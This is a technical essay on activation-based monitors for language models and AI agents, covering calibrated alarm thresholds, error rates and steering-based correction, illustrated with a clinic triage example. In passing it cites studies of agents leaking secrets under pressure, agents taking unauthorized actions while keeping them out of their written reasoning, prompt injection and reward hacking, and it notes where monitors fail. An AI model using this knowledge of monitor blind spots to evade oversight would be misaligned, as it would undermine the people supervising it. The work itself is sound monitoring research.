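A finding about a model's internals should make a prediction about behaviour that an experiment could contradict. If the finding is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the model should behave worse when the test is more realistic. Steering the model's activations can provide further evidence if steering in random directions does not have the same effect. Where possible, investigators should also look for a cause outside the activations, as Anthropic did when it found the mistranslated training examples. If the behaviour alone is dangerous enough, the developer should hold back the release without waiting for an internal explanation.

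Evidence in favour of release has to meet a stricter standard, because an audit that finds nothing may simply have missed the problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would detect one 15 percent of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.086

or 8.6 percent, hardly lower than before. Ten such audits would reduce it to about 2 percent if their mistakes were independent, but audits that use the same tool on the same layer will tend to miss the same things. Before a developer counts a clean internal audit in favour of release, it should therefore measure how often the same procedure finds comparable problems planted in a similar model.

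## Turning a score into an alarm with a known error rate

An alarm has to handle every case as it arrives, using a rule set in advance, whereas an investigator can spend days on one odd reading. If the clinic's nurse must open any message above a threshold within ten minutes, the clinic needs to know beforehand how often the alarm will interrupt her for nothing and how many emergencies it will miss. Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, set out what is needed, beyond a good AUROC, to know these error rates, and applied those requirements to monitors in four settings, where none of the monitors met them all.

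### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of emergencies at the same false-alarm limit. Suppose each is tested on 100 emergencies and 100 harmless messages. With the first, 84 emergencies score above every harmless message, and the other 16 score above exactly half of them. The AUROC is (84 × 100 + 16 × 50)/10,000, or 0.92. With the second, eight harmless messages score above every emergency and the other 92 score below every emergency, which also gives 0.92. If the clinic can tolerate at most five false alarms per 100 harmless messages, the first detector catches 84 emergencies and the second catches none.

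When an alarm has a tight limit on false alarms, its performance depends almost entirely on the few harmless messages that score highest, so a change that lowers the AUROC can still improve the alarm. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this time concentrating the training on low false-alarm rates. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10 percent false alarms, the monitor caught 81 percent of refusals, up from 78 percent, with fewer false alarms than before. A similar attempt at the 5 percent setting reduced detection from 72 to 57 percent.

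*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with three language models that read the text of requests about computer security, 1,000 of them harmful and 750 harmless. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but all three language models did better at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. *PSA*, a forum post about reporting such results in alignment research, recommends giving the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent.

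### Eight things to settle before the test

Gao lists eight things developers should settle before they see any test results: the target, what else is observable, the identity of cases, the timing, the unit, the comparator, the calibration and the cost. Changing any of them changes what the error rate measures, so applying a rate found under one set of choices to another requires further evidence.

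A probe can score almost perfectly on an event that differs slightly from the target, which is the event the alarm should detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied probes for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent reads. Their probe separated cases with an injection from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but it scored 0.489, no better than guessing, at telling real injections from scrambled controls. It was probably responding to the presence of extra material rather than its meaning.

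A monitor's accuracy can depend on when it takes its reading. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), an AI agent held a secret, such as an access token, and a second agent pressed it for up to twenty rounds to reveal it. A probe read the first agent's activations at each call, just before the model wrote a reply or used a tool. The probe identified the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC was 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53 for predicting whether the episode would ever end in a leak. An operator who needs several rounds' warning could not use this probe.

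The unit is what the clinic counts alarms by, such as a message, a conversation or a patient. Identity determines which cases are too closely related to count as separate. If one patient's messages appear in both the training and the test data, a probe may score well on the test by recognising that patient. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. Results on the other 762 were almost the same, so the overlap did little harm in that case.

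The baseline for the alarm is a strong detector that uses only what someone without access to the activations could read at the same moment, such as the patient's messages, her record and the drafted reply. Calibrating the alarm requires labelled cases and a rule for setting the threshold from them. The alarm's drawbacks include the nurse's time, the computation, any delay to patients and the harm from mistaken actions.

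These choices determine which of three claims the evidence can support. The weakest is that the information is accessible, meaning that a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases better than chance. A stronger claim is that the activations add predictive value, which requires that they improve on the comparator by more than chance would explain. The strongest is that the alarm policy is valid, which requires a threshold set on independent cases, a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit on new cases, enough real problems to measure detection, and a statement of the harms and expenses involved. Even a valid alarm may not improve outcomes, because that depends on the action it triggers.

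Gao requires each of the three claims to be met before the next, so a monitor that does not beat the comparator can't qualify for the last one. This requirement makes sense in a study of what activations contribute, but it is too strict for a clinic. An alarm with a known error rate protects patients equally well whether or not a text classifier could have matched it. The comparison matters when the clinic is choosing between the monitor and the classifier.

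### How false alarms add up

Suppose the probe raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless messages, and a conversation contains ten messages. If the alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation sets off at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The same calculation for other lengths gives the following rates.

| Messages in the conversation | Harmless conversations with at least one alarm |
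|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

To keep the rate for ten-message conversations at 5 percent, the clinic would need a rate of about 0.5 percent per message.

Messages in the same conversation are rarely independent. If a few patients with an alarming style set off the probe with every message, the rate per conversation stays at 5 percent. If no conversation sets off more than one alarm, the rate is 10 × 5, or 50 percent. The rate per message is compatible with any rate per conversation between these two figures, and testing more messages does not narrow the range, so the clinic has to count the conversations that set off an alarm.

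The leaking-secret experiment shows how large the effect can be. Raghav set the threshold so that 5 percent of calls in harmless control episodes exceeded it. Episodes in which the agent resisted pressure had a median of 23 calls. If alarms were independent, 69 percent of these episodes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59 percent, because alarms clustered in the same episodes. At this threshold the probe caught 82 percent of leaking calls, and 24 percent of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of the episodes in which the agent resisted pressure had an alarm. At that setting, the probe caught 26 percent of leaking episodes. An operator who sends single calls to a reviewer could use the first threshold, but one who stops the agent at any alarm would need the second.

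### Setting the threshold, and when to leave the alarm off

The clinic can fix this by setting the threshold on whole conversations. It takes harmless conversations, which must not have been used to build the probe, and records only the highest score in each. If it chooses a threshold that 5 percent of these scores exceed, about 5 percent of harmless conversations will set off the alarm, no matter how the scores cluster within each one. When Raghav instead set the threshold for whole episodes on the training data, it flagged 29 percent of the non-leaking test episodes, not 5 percent.

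Even with new conversations, the true error rate is only approximately 5 percent, because a sample never matches the population exactly. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each, chose a threshold that kept the observed error rate at or below 5 percent. The true rate was above 5 percent for about half of these thresholds.

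Gao uses a stricter rule of the kind that Tong and colleagues developed. The clinic lists the highest scores among its harmless conversations in descending order. Setting the threshold at the top score gives the fewest false alarms, and each step down the list catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. For each position on the list, a formula based on the beta distribution gives an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate, at 95 percent confidence. The clinic chooses the lowest score whose bound is within the clinic's limit, and the alarm goes off only for scores strictly above it.

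With 100 harmless conversations and a limit of 5 percent, the clinic can set the alarm threshold as low as the second-highest score, where the upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is 4.7 percent. A threshold at the sixth-highest score would give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent on these 100 conversations, but the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

If even the top score has a bound above the limit, no threshold is acceptable and the alarm must stay off. This happens when there are too few harmless conversations. The chance that all of n independent conversations fall among the lowest-scoring 95 percent is 0.95ⁿ, and in that event even the top score is too low to serve as a threshold. To keep this chance at or below 5 percent, the clinic needs

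n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

so at least 59 harmless conversations. A limit of 10 percent requires 29, and a limit of 1 percent requires 299. They have to be independent, so 59 conversations with the same patient would not do. Nor does reaching this number guarantee that the alarm will catch anything. A probe that gave out random scores could satisfy the rule.

Other researchers apply similar rules to sequences of scores. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set their threshold using the highest value in each of an AI agent's successful runs, and found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough in practice. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, which keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit only on average over many possible calibration sets. By their formula, the weaker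 guarantee needs only 19 harmless cases for a 5 percent limit, but the false-alarm rate of any one threshold may exceed that limit. They suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough data. That describes most high-stakes uses, since a clinic, for example, relies on a single threshold.

Both guarantees assume that future harmless cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and calibration data alone can't confirm that.

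### Four settings and their results

Gao compared detectors that used only observable material, only activations, or both, in two settings. The first used the high-stakes messages that McKenzie and colleagues collected. In the second, the task was to predict, before the small language model Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request.

The other two settings used agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the agent received a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the monitor predicted at the next step whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the alarm, and as caught if any unsafe attempt did, so a case with both kinds of attempt entered both counts. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent used customer-records software in a web browser, and the monitor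 predicted before each action whether the task would fail.

The table gives the results for the detectors that combined activations with observable material.

| | High-stakes messages | Refusals | Planted instructions | Web task failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent negative cases for calibration | 69 | 372 | 100 | 23 |
| AUROC | 0.957 | 0.935 | 0.799 | 0.871 |
| 5% limit: false alarms | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0% | alarm off |
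| 5% limit: detection rate | 64% | 72% | 3% | alarm off |
| 10% limit: false alarms | 2.3% | 9.1% | 20.0% | alarm off |
| 10% limit: detection rate | 74% | 78% | 58% | alarm off |
| Strongest claim supported | adds predictive value | adds predictive value | accessible | accessible |

Adding activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5 percent limit, the text-only detector caught 38 percent of high-stakes messages, and the combined detector caught 64 percent. For refusals, detection rose from 61 to 72 percent. Neither combined detector reached the 80 percent detection that Gao had required at both limits. Gao acknowledges that this figure is a choice, and another operator could reasonably set a different one. A filter that catches 64 percent of high-stakes messages and flags fewer than 1 percent of the others could be worth having if something else catches the rest. The evidence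 is also weaker than a fresh experiment's would be, because researchers had already inspected earlier results on both data sets.

The widest gap between ranking and detection was on AgentDojo. In a secondary analysis, a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But at the threshold for a 5 percent limit, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The main activation monitor, which used only the last token, had a lower AUROC of 0.80 but caught two of the 38.

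With the false-alarm limit set at 10 percent, the main monitor set off false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 percent. The combined detector did so in 15, or 20.0 percent, and the text-only detector also reached 20.0 percent, so the excess was not limited to detectors that use activations. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17 percent. Both sets came from one benchmark, with the same agent and the same attack, and differed only in the users' tasks. A clinic that calibrates its alarm in summer and uses it during a winter flu epidemic can expect a larger difference.

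The overall false-alarm rate can also hide higher rates in some groups. At the 5 percent limit, the text-only detector raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3 percent on those tasks, compared with 2.7 percent overall. With only two false alarms, the difference could be chance. But a clinic might find a similar concentration among patients who write in a second language, and it would need at least 59 harmless conversations from those patients to certify a 5 percent rate for them separately.

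The web setting had 23 independent negative cases for calibration, too few even for a 10 percent limit, so the rule left the alarm off. Gao rightly does not report this as a false-alarm rate of zero, since the alarm had no chance to go off.

These tests are too narrow to show how often activation alarms fail in general. Both agent settings used a single layer of one model with 7 billion parameters, and AgentDojo covered one kind of attack. It also had only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. The results depend heavily on the number of attempts counted per case. When Gao counted one instead of ten, the text-only detector caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent limit, rather than 2 of 38. Nobody measured the burden of a review or an unnecessary block, so the results cannot show whether any of these alarms would have been worth running.

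More calibration data can bring the false-alarm rate close to its target. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on a much larger model and set its threshold on whole sessions, so that the probe flagged at most 5 percent of 3,846 harmless sessions. On a separate test set, it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions and detected 93 percent of harmful passages. A language model supplied the labels, so the 93 percent measures agreement with that model's judgments. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent, probably because the calibration sessions were deliberately difficult.

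### What activations can add to the text

In both agent settings, activations brought no clear improvement over the observable material. There is a mathematical reason why a strong enough reader of the text should never need them. A model computes its activations from its input by fixed arithmetic, so A = f(O), where A is the activations and O is everything the model has read, including any words it has already written. An alarm rule that uses the activations, h(A), is therefore also a rule that uses the input, h(f(O)). Anyone with the input and a copy of the model could recompute the activations and apply the rule. In the notation of information theory,

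I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that once O is known, A carries no further information about whether the case is a problem, Y. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had made a similar argument about BERT, an early language model. They proved that, under a mild assumption, its activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

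Real readers have limited time, skill and training data. A large number determines its prime factors, but being given the factors saves a great deal of work. Similarly, the model has already related the patient's numb hand to her dizziness and her new pill, and a linear probe can learn to use the result from relatively few examples. Pimentel and colleagues accept that activations may make information easier to extract, and note that researchers had no rigorous definition of "easier". *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers a measure based on what a reader can learn from limited data. By this measure, processing an input can add information.

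A probe's lead over a text reader may only mean that the text reader was weak. In the leaking-secret experiment, a commercial text monitor with no training on the task had an AUROC of 0.75, far below the probe's 0.98 on the same test calls. But a simple word-count classifier, which Raghav trained on the same labelled calls as the probe, reached 0.96. Most of the probe's apparent advantage came from its training examples. A fair comparison therefore requires a text reader trained on the same labelled data as the probe, and a probe's lead is not in itself evidence that the model is hiding something.

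Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, whereas Barez and colleagues recommend simple ones. A simple probe's success is better evidence about how the model represents a property. An alarm, however, must be accurate on new cases, so a more complex probe is acceptable if it meets that requirement.

Activations are likely to help most when the monitor's text leaves something out. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tried to forecast when AI agents would take unauthorized actions. Activations at the moment of decision gave an AUROC of 0.941, but a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning did slightly better. When the agents were instructed to keep permissions out of that reasoning, activations forecast the lies that followed with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the monitor. The information argument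 still holds here, because the reasoning is only part of what the model has processed. An operator who can't obtain the rest, or can't afford to have a monitor read it, has good reason to use a probe.

A probe can also be the better choice when it is no more accurate than a text-only detector, because it can require less computation. The text-only detector in the AgentDojo test used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, twice the size of the agent it was monitoring. Saving the activations for a probe added no measurable delay to single requests.

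### What a sound report contains

The table shows how the clinic could report its alarm. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | At least two of three physicians judge that the patient needs care within an hour |
| Observable material | The patient's messages so far, her record and the drafted reply |
| Identity | Each patient's conversations belong to only one of the training, calibration and test sets |
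| Timing | After each message, before the reply goes out |
| Unit | One conversation, however many alarms it sets off |
| Comparator | A text classifier with the same training labels and the same threshold rule |
| Calibration | 400 harmless conversations from 400 patients; limit of 5% at 95% confidence; threshold at the 13th-highest of their highest scores |
| False alarms in a later month | 21 of 500 harmless conversations: 4.2% (95% interval 2.8 to 6.3%) |
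| False alarms by language | English 12 of 420 (2.9%); Spanish 9 of 80 (11.3%) |
| Detection in the same month | 45 of 60 emergencies: 75% (95% interval 63 to 84%) |
| Comparator's detection | 39 of 60 emergencies: 65%, with 22 false alarms |
| Cost | 3 minutes of a nurse's time per alarm |
| Expected workload | Per 1,000 conversations with 20 emergencies: 15 real alarms and 41 false ones, taking just under 3 hours |
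| Scope | The named version of the model, for this clinic's patients |

In these entries, the alarm kept roughly to its limit overall but not for patients who write in Spanish, and the clinic should investigate this before relying on it. The case for using activations is weaker than the two detection rates suggest. Suppose the probe caught ten emergencies that the text classifier missed, and missed four that the classifier caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the alarm needs access to the model's internals.

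The last entry records when the report expires. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on several models and tested them after routine updates. The probes mostly kept working when a model was compressed by storing its weights less precisely, but fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most. After any fine-tuning, the clinic should switch the alarm off or treat its error rate as unknown until the probe has passed a new test.

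## Choosing what an alarm sets off: review, blocking or correction

A clinic that knows how often its alarm is wrong still has to decide what the alarm should set off. The software could send the drafted reply as usual and ask a nurse to check it within ten minutes. It could block the reply until a nurse has checked it. Or it could try to correct the model by changing its activations so that it writes a better reply. Correction delays nobody and takes no staff time, but it can also spoil good replies, so the clinic has to count those as well as the bad replies it repairs.

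### The break-even condition

Vasudev and colleagues count both by running the same tasks with and without an intervention. Let p be the failure rate without it. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes when the intervention is on. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p·(r + d) > d, so the condition is

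p > d / (r + d)

An intervention that rescues failing cases and disrupts correct ones at the same rate helps only when the model fails more than half the time. If it disrupts at three times the rate it rescues, the model has to fail more than 75 percent of the time.

The researchers tried this on three AI agents, using the critic with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or showed the agent a warning. The table gives the percentage-point change in success rate for the version that worked best with each agent.

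| Test | Success without intervention | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions that combine several facts | 57 to 70% | −2.3 | 0.0 | −25.5 |
| GAIA, assistant tasks with web and other tools | 19 to 47% | −4.4 | −4.4 | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 6 to 16% | +2.8 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

The loss of about 26 points on HotPotQA is better supported than the other large loss, on GAIA, which had only 30 tasks. The gain of 2.8 points on household tasks was small but statistically significant, and a pilot on 50 of those tasks had predicted a gain. Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 82 percent (0.56/0.68, with r about 12 percent and d about 56 percent). Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on an intervention. The advice is sound, but an agent that succeeds one time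 in ten has only about five successes in 50 attempts, so a pilot of that size gives a very rough estimate of d.

The condition applies to probes as well as to this critic, a small language model, because p, r and d depend only on how tasks end with and without the intervention.

A more accurate critic would not have changed the results much. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without interruptions, 51 percent with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49 percent when the software interrupted it equally often at random. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves. The researchers calculated that a perfect critic, intervening only in attempts that were going to fail, could have raised MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 4 points. The model failed in 36 percent of attempts, so this would have prevented about one failure in nine. Choosing the better of two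 finished attempts could have raised the success rate by 11 points.

In every disruption the researchers analysed, the agent would have answered correctly almost at once without the intervention. In one case, the agent could already name the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but the warnings led it to search until it ran out of steps without answering. The researchers suggest never intervening in the first two steps.

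### How a probe can shift the balance

If the software acts only on flagged cases, the condition applies only to those cases, so p is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and r and d are the rates among flagged cases. A good detector raises p, which can make an otherwise harmful action useful.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a correction with and without a probe to trigger it. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems in numbered steps. The probe, a linear classifier trained on how the activations changed between the late steps, predicted wrong answers just before the model gave them, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. The correction inserted the marker for a further step, so that the model kept reasoning instead of answering. Inserting the marker in every problem lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while inserting it only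 in the 12.3 percent of problems that the probe flagged raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

The probe flagged about 162 problems, 90 of which the model was getting wrong. The extra step fixed 26 of those 90 (r = 0.29) and broke 14 of the other 72 (d = 0.19). At these rates, the break-even share of failures is 0.40, and the share among flagged problems was higher, at 0.56. Among all the problems, failures were evidently too rare to justify applying the extra step to every one.

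Some actions do harm even when limited to the problems a probe flags, though. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" lowered performance by 30.5 points when the software did it every time, and still lowered it by 0.7 points when the software did it only for flagged problems. The probe's AUROC also fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general knowledge questions. When a probe is weaker, fewer of its flags are real failures, so an action that helps on one kind of task may do harm on another.

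### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu and colleagues ran the most direct test of correction in a clinical setting. They assembled 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages from Medicaid patients. Three physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk, and that 256 were benign. A language model wrote a free-text assessment of each case. Software then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" to decide whether the model had detected a hazard.

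Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, although a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.982. Steerling-8B, the model with a concept bottleneck, detected 51. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of using the models' internals to correct their failures to detect hazards.

With Steerling-8B, they overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. With Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and held the top 20 at their average level in hazards the model detected. The other two methods steered Qwen along the difference between its average activations for detected hazards and for missed ones. One did this at layer 22, which they chose by tracking how highly the model ranked words such as "emergency" at each layer, and the other at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

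| Method, at its best setting | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B, physician-written cases) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Overwriting random concepts, as a control | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Holding autoencoder features at a fixed level (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

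The concept method did no better than random interference. It performed best with the hazard concepts switched off, although a real correction should require switching them on.

The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. No output changed at all, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the feature levels or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but such a uniform result could also mean that the software failed to apply the intervention. A positive control, in which the same code produces a known effect, would have shown whether the software was working. The autoencoder was also poor, since it used an average of 1,455 features per token instead of a handful.

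Steering at layer 23 did best. It corrected 19 of the 79 hazards Qwen had missed (r = 0.24) and lost 4 of the 65 it had detected (d = 0.06), so the break-even failure rate is about 0.20. Qwen's failure rate was much higher, at 0.55 (79 of 144 hazards), so by these counts the correction was worth making. It raised detection from 45 to 56 percent, a net gain of 15 hazards, but left three quarters of the missed hazards unfixed. The paper's title, *Interpretability without actionability*, is too pessimistic about this method if the counts are right.

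### Do the triage results hold up?

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how steering affected the 256 benign cases, and steering towards detecting hazards could easily cause false alarms. Among 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, a gain of 15 in 144 hazards would mean catching about six more. If steering also raised the false-alarm rate on the other 940 messages by 0.7 percentage points, it would create as many errors as it removed.

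The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues tested the steering direction on the same hazards they used to compute it, and the best result came from the highest of five strengths. The unsteered replies involved random sampling, whereas the steered model always chose its most probable next word, so some replies would have changed even without steering. At a strength of 1, steering fixed five hazards and broke five, while a random direction fixed seven and broke seven. At the highest strength, steering fixed nineteen and broke four, which is too uneven to be chance alone, but the study did not test a random direction at that strength.

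A larger problem is that the software counted some detected hazards as missed. The model often addressed the care coordinator and wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the software's list of phrases. A refined list raised Qwen's measured detection rate without steering from 0.451 to 0.729. The model had therefore detected about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed, and some of the 19 corrections may have been only changes of wording. The failure rate fell to 0.27, not far above the break-even point of 0.20. If r and d stayed the same, the net gain would shrink from 15 hazards to about three.

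Basu and colleagues reply that the original list affected steered and unsteered answers alike. That is true only if steering doesn't change the wording, and the reply doesn't restore the higher failure rate. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) similarly found that accuracy depended on the form of the answer. On 60 clinical cases, one small model was 17 points more accurate when it answered freely than when it chose from four options, while a larger model from the same family was 10 points less accurate.

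The study's headline figure is a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside the model and the model's output. Basu and colleagues subtracted the model's detection rate of 45 percent from the probe's AUROC of 98 percent, but the two measure different things. A system that flags nothing has a detection rate of zero and one that flags everything has a rate of 100 percent, yet both have an AUROC of 50 percent. A fair comparison would set the probe's detection rate against the model's.

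The paper doesn't report what share of hazards the probe caught, but we can estimate it from the probe's accuracy of 96.25 percent. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so it missed at most 15 hazards and caught at least 90 percent. With the refined list, the model caught 73 percent. The probe's detection rate was therefore 17 to 27 percentage points higher on this data.

Where the cases came from raises a further doubt. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A detector that only recognised the physician's writing would catch 92 percent of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 27 percent, and its AUROC would be

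(1 + 0.917 − 0.266) / 2 = 0.83

The appendix doesn't report the probe's results separately for each source, but the overall AUROC of 0.982 sets rough limits on them. It means that the probe wrongly ranked about 660 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case (144 × 256). Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC for those cases would be about 0.93, so the probe must have done more than recognise the source. But if all 660 were among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the kind a clinic would use the probe on, the AUROC for those messages would be only about 0.71.

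It is also unclear how much the probe depends on anything the model has worked out, because it averaged activations over all the words of a case and already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports the same effect in arithmetic problems, where averaged activations gave an AUROC of about 0.91 before the model had done any processing, while the last token's activations gave 0.5. Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. In their 60 cases, all from one collection, probes identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00.

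### Correction in other studies

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a larger medical test of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 examination questions. The test targeted failures in which the model reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually gets right. A probe identified these failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, only about five points better than always guessing the more common category. None of 29 steering settings reliably improved performance, and one that applied a general "correct answer" direction to every question reduced it by 12.1 points. Steering only when the probe raised an alarm did not help significantly either. A positive control confirmed that the same code could make the model refuse requests.

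Deleting the failure direction from the activations fixed 131 answers and broke 177, while deleting random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the failure direction and the computation the model needs to answer at all. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations did better, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104, for a net gain of 2.8 points. Answers can therefore be corrected through activations, but this method still broke one answer in twelve.

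A probe trained to predict correct answers was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Its AUROC on the test questions was only 0.61, but when the model answered just the 60 percent of questions with the best probe scores, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 percent. Someone else has to answer the remaining 40 percent. Taking the majority of ten answers from the model gave 72.7 percent accuracy on all the questions but used ten times the computation.

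Two actions with similar net gains can carry different risks. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems and compared several responses to a probe's alarm. With one small model and 65 problems, making the model redo the earlier step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Generating four continuations and using the probe to choose among them corrected four and made one wrong. Telling the model to recheck had no effect. Redoing the step has a larger net gain than choosing among continuations, 5 against 3. But if making a correct answer wrong does twice as much harm as leaving a wrong one, redoing the step has a net loss of 11, while choosing among continuations has a net gain of 2.

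Their probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so it would trigger many unnecessary corrections. Correction can also fail when the alarm is right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that having a model retry flagged problems lowered its accuracy, and that even a perfect trigger raised accuracy by only about 1 percent, because the model repeated the flawed computation.

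As Bajwa and Poesio's steering results suggested, a direction that detects a problem may not control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a hallucination detector with an AUROC of 1.0. The cosine between its direction and the direction that changed the model's behaviour was about 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The cosine did not reliably predict whether steering would work in other cases, so developers still need to test steering directly. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the hallucinations in models of several sizes and designs. The paper recommends pairing such a probe with abstention or a search for supporting documents.

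A more selective form of steering, activation capping, builds the alarm into the correction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) writes it as

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

where h is the list of activations, v is a direction of length 1 and τ is the threshold. If v·h is 5 and τ is 3, the method subtracts 2v, which brings the value down to 3. If v·h is 2, nothing changes. A lower cap has a stronger effect but alters more of the model's ordinary reasoning.

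The choice of direction also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used capping to reduce harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. One of two similar directions prevented fewer harmful replies than the other and did more damage to the model's other abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, proposes choosing the strongest steering that lowers scores on protected tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 points. Steering within these limits still sometimes damaged abilities the tests did not cover.

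If a model keeps making the same kind of mistake, the clinic may do better to change the model's instructions or train it further. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

### The workload of human review

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for people to review. As an illustration, suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 60 of them hazards, and its probe detects 95 percent of hazards but also flags 10 percent of harmless messages. The probe then flags 57 hazards and 94 harmless messages, so 38 percent of its 151 flags are correct. At three minutes per message, a nurse would need about seven and a half hours to review the flagged messages, compared with 50 hours to read all 1,000.

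The same probe does a very different job where hazards are rarer or more common.

| Hazards among 1,000 messages | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 57 | 94 | 38% | 3 |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% | 10 |

On its own, Qwen would detect 27 of the 60 hazards by the original list of phrases and 44 by the refined one. Steering would add about six on the favourable estimate. With review, a nurse would see 57 of the hazards and catch 51 if she recognised nine in ten. How well she judges them depends on how the clinic presents the flags, and she may become careless when most flags are false.

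The comparison also depends on how well the probe works on real messages. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.7 might flag 70 percent of hazards and 30 percent of the other messages. The nurse would then see 42 true flags and 282 false ones, and the probe would miss 18 hazards.

### Weighing the three actions

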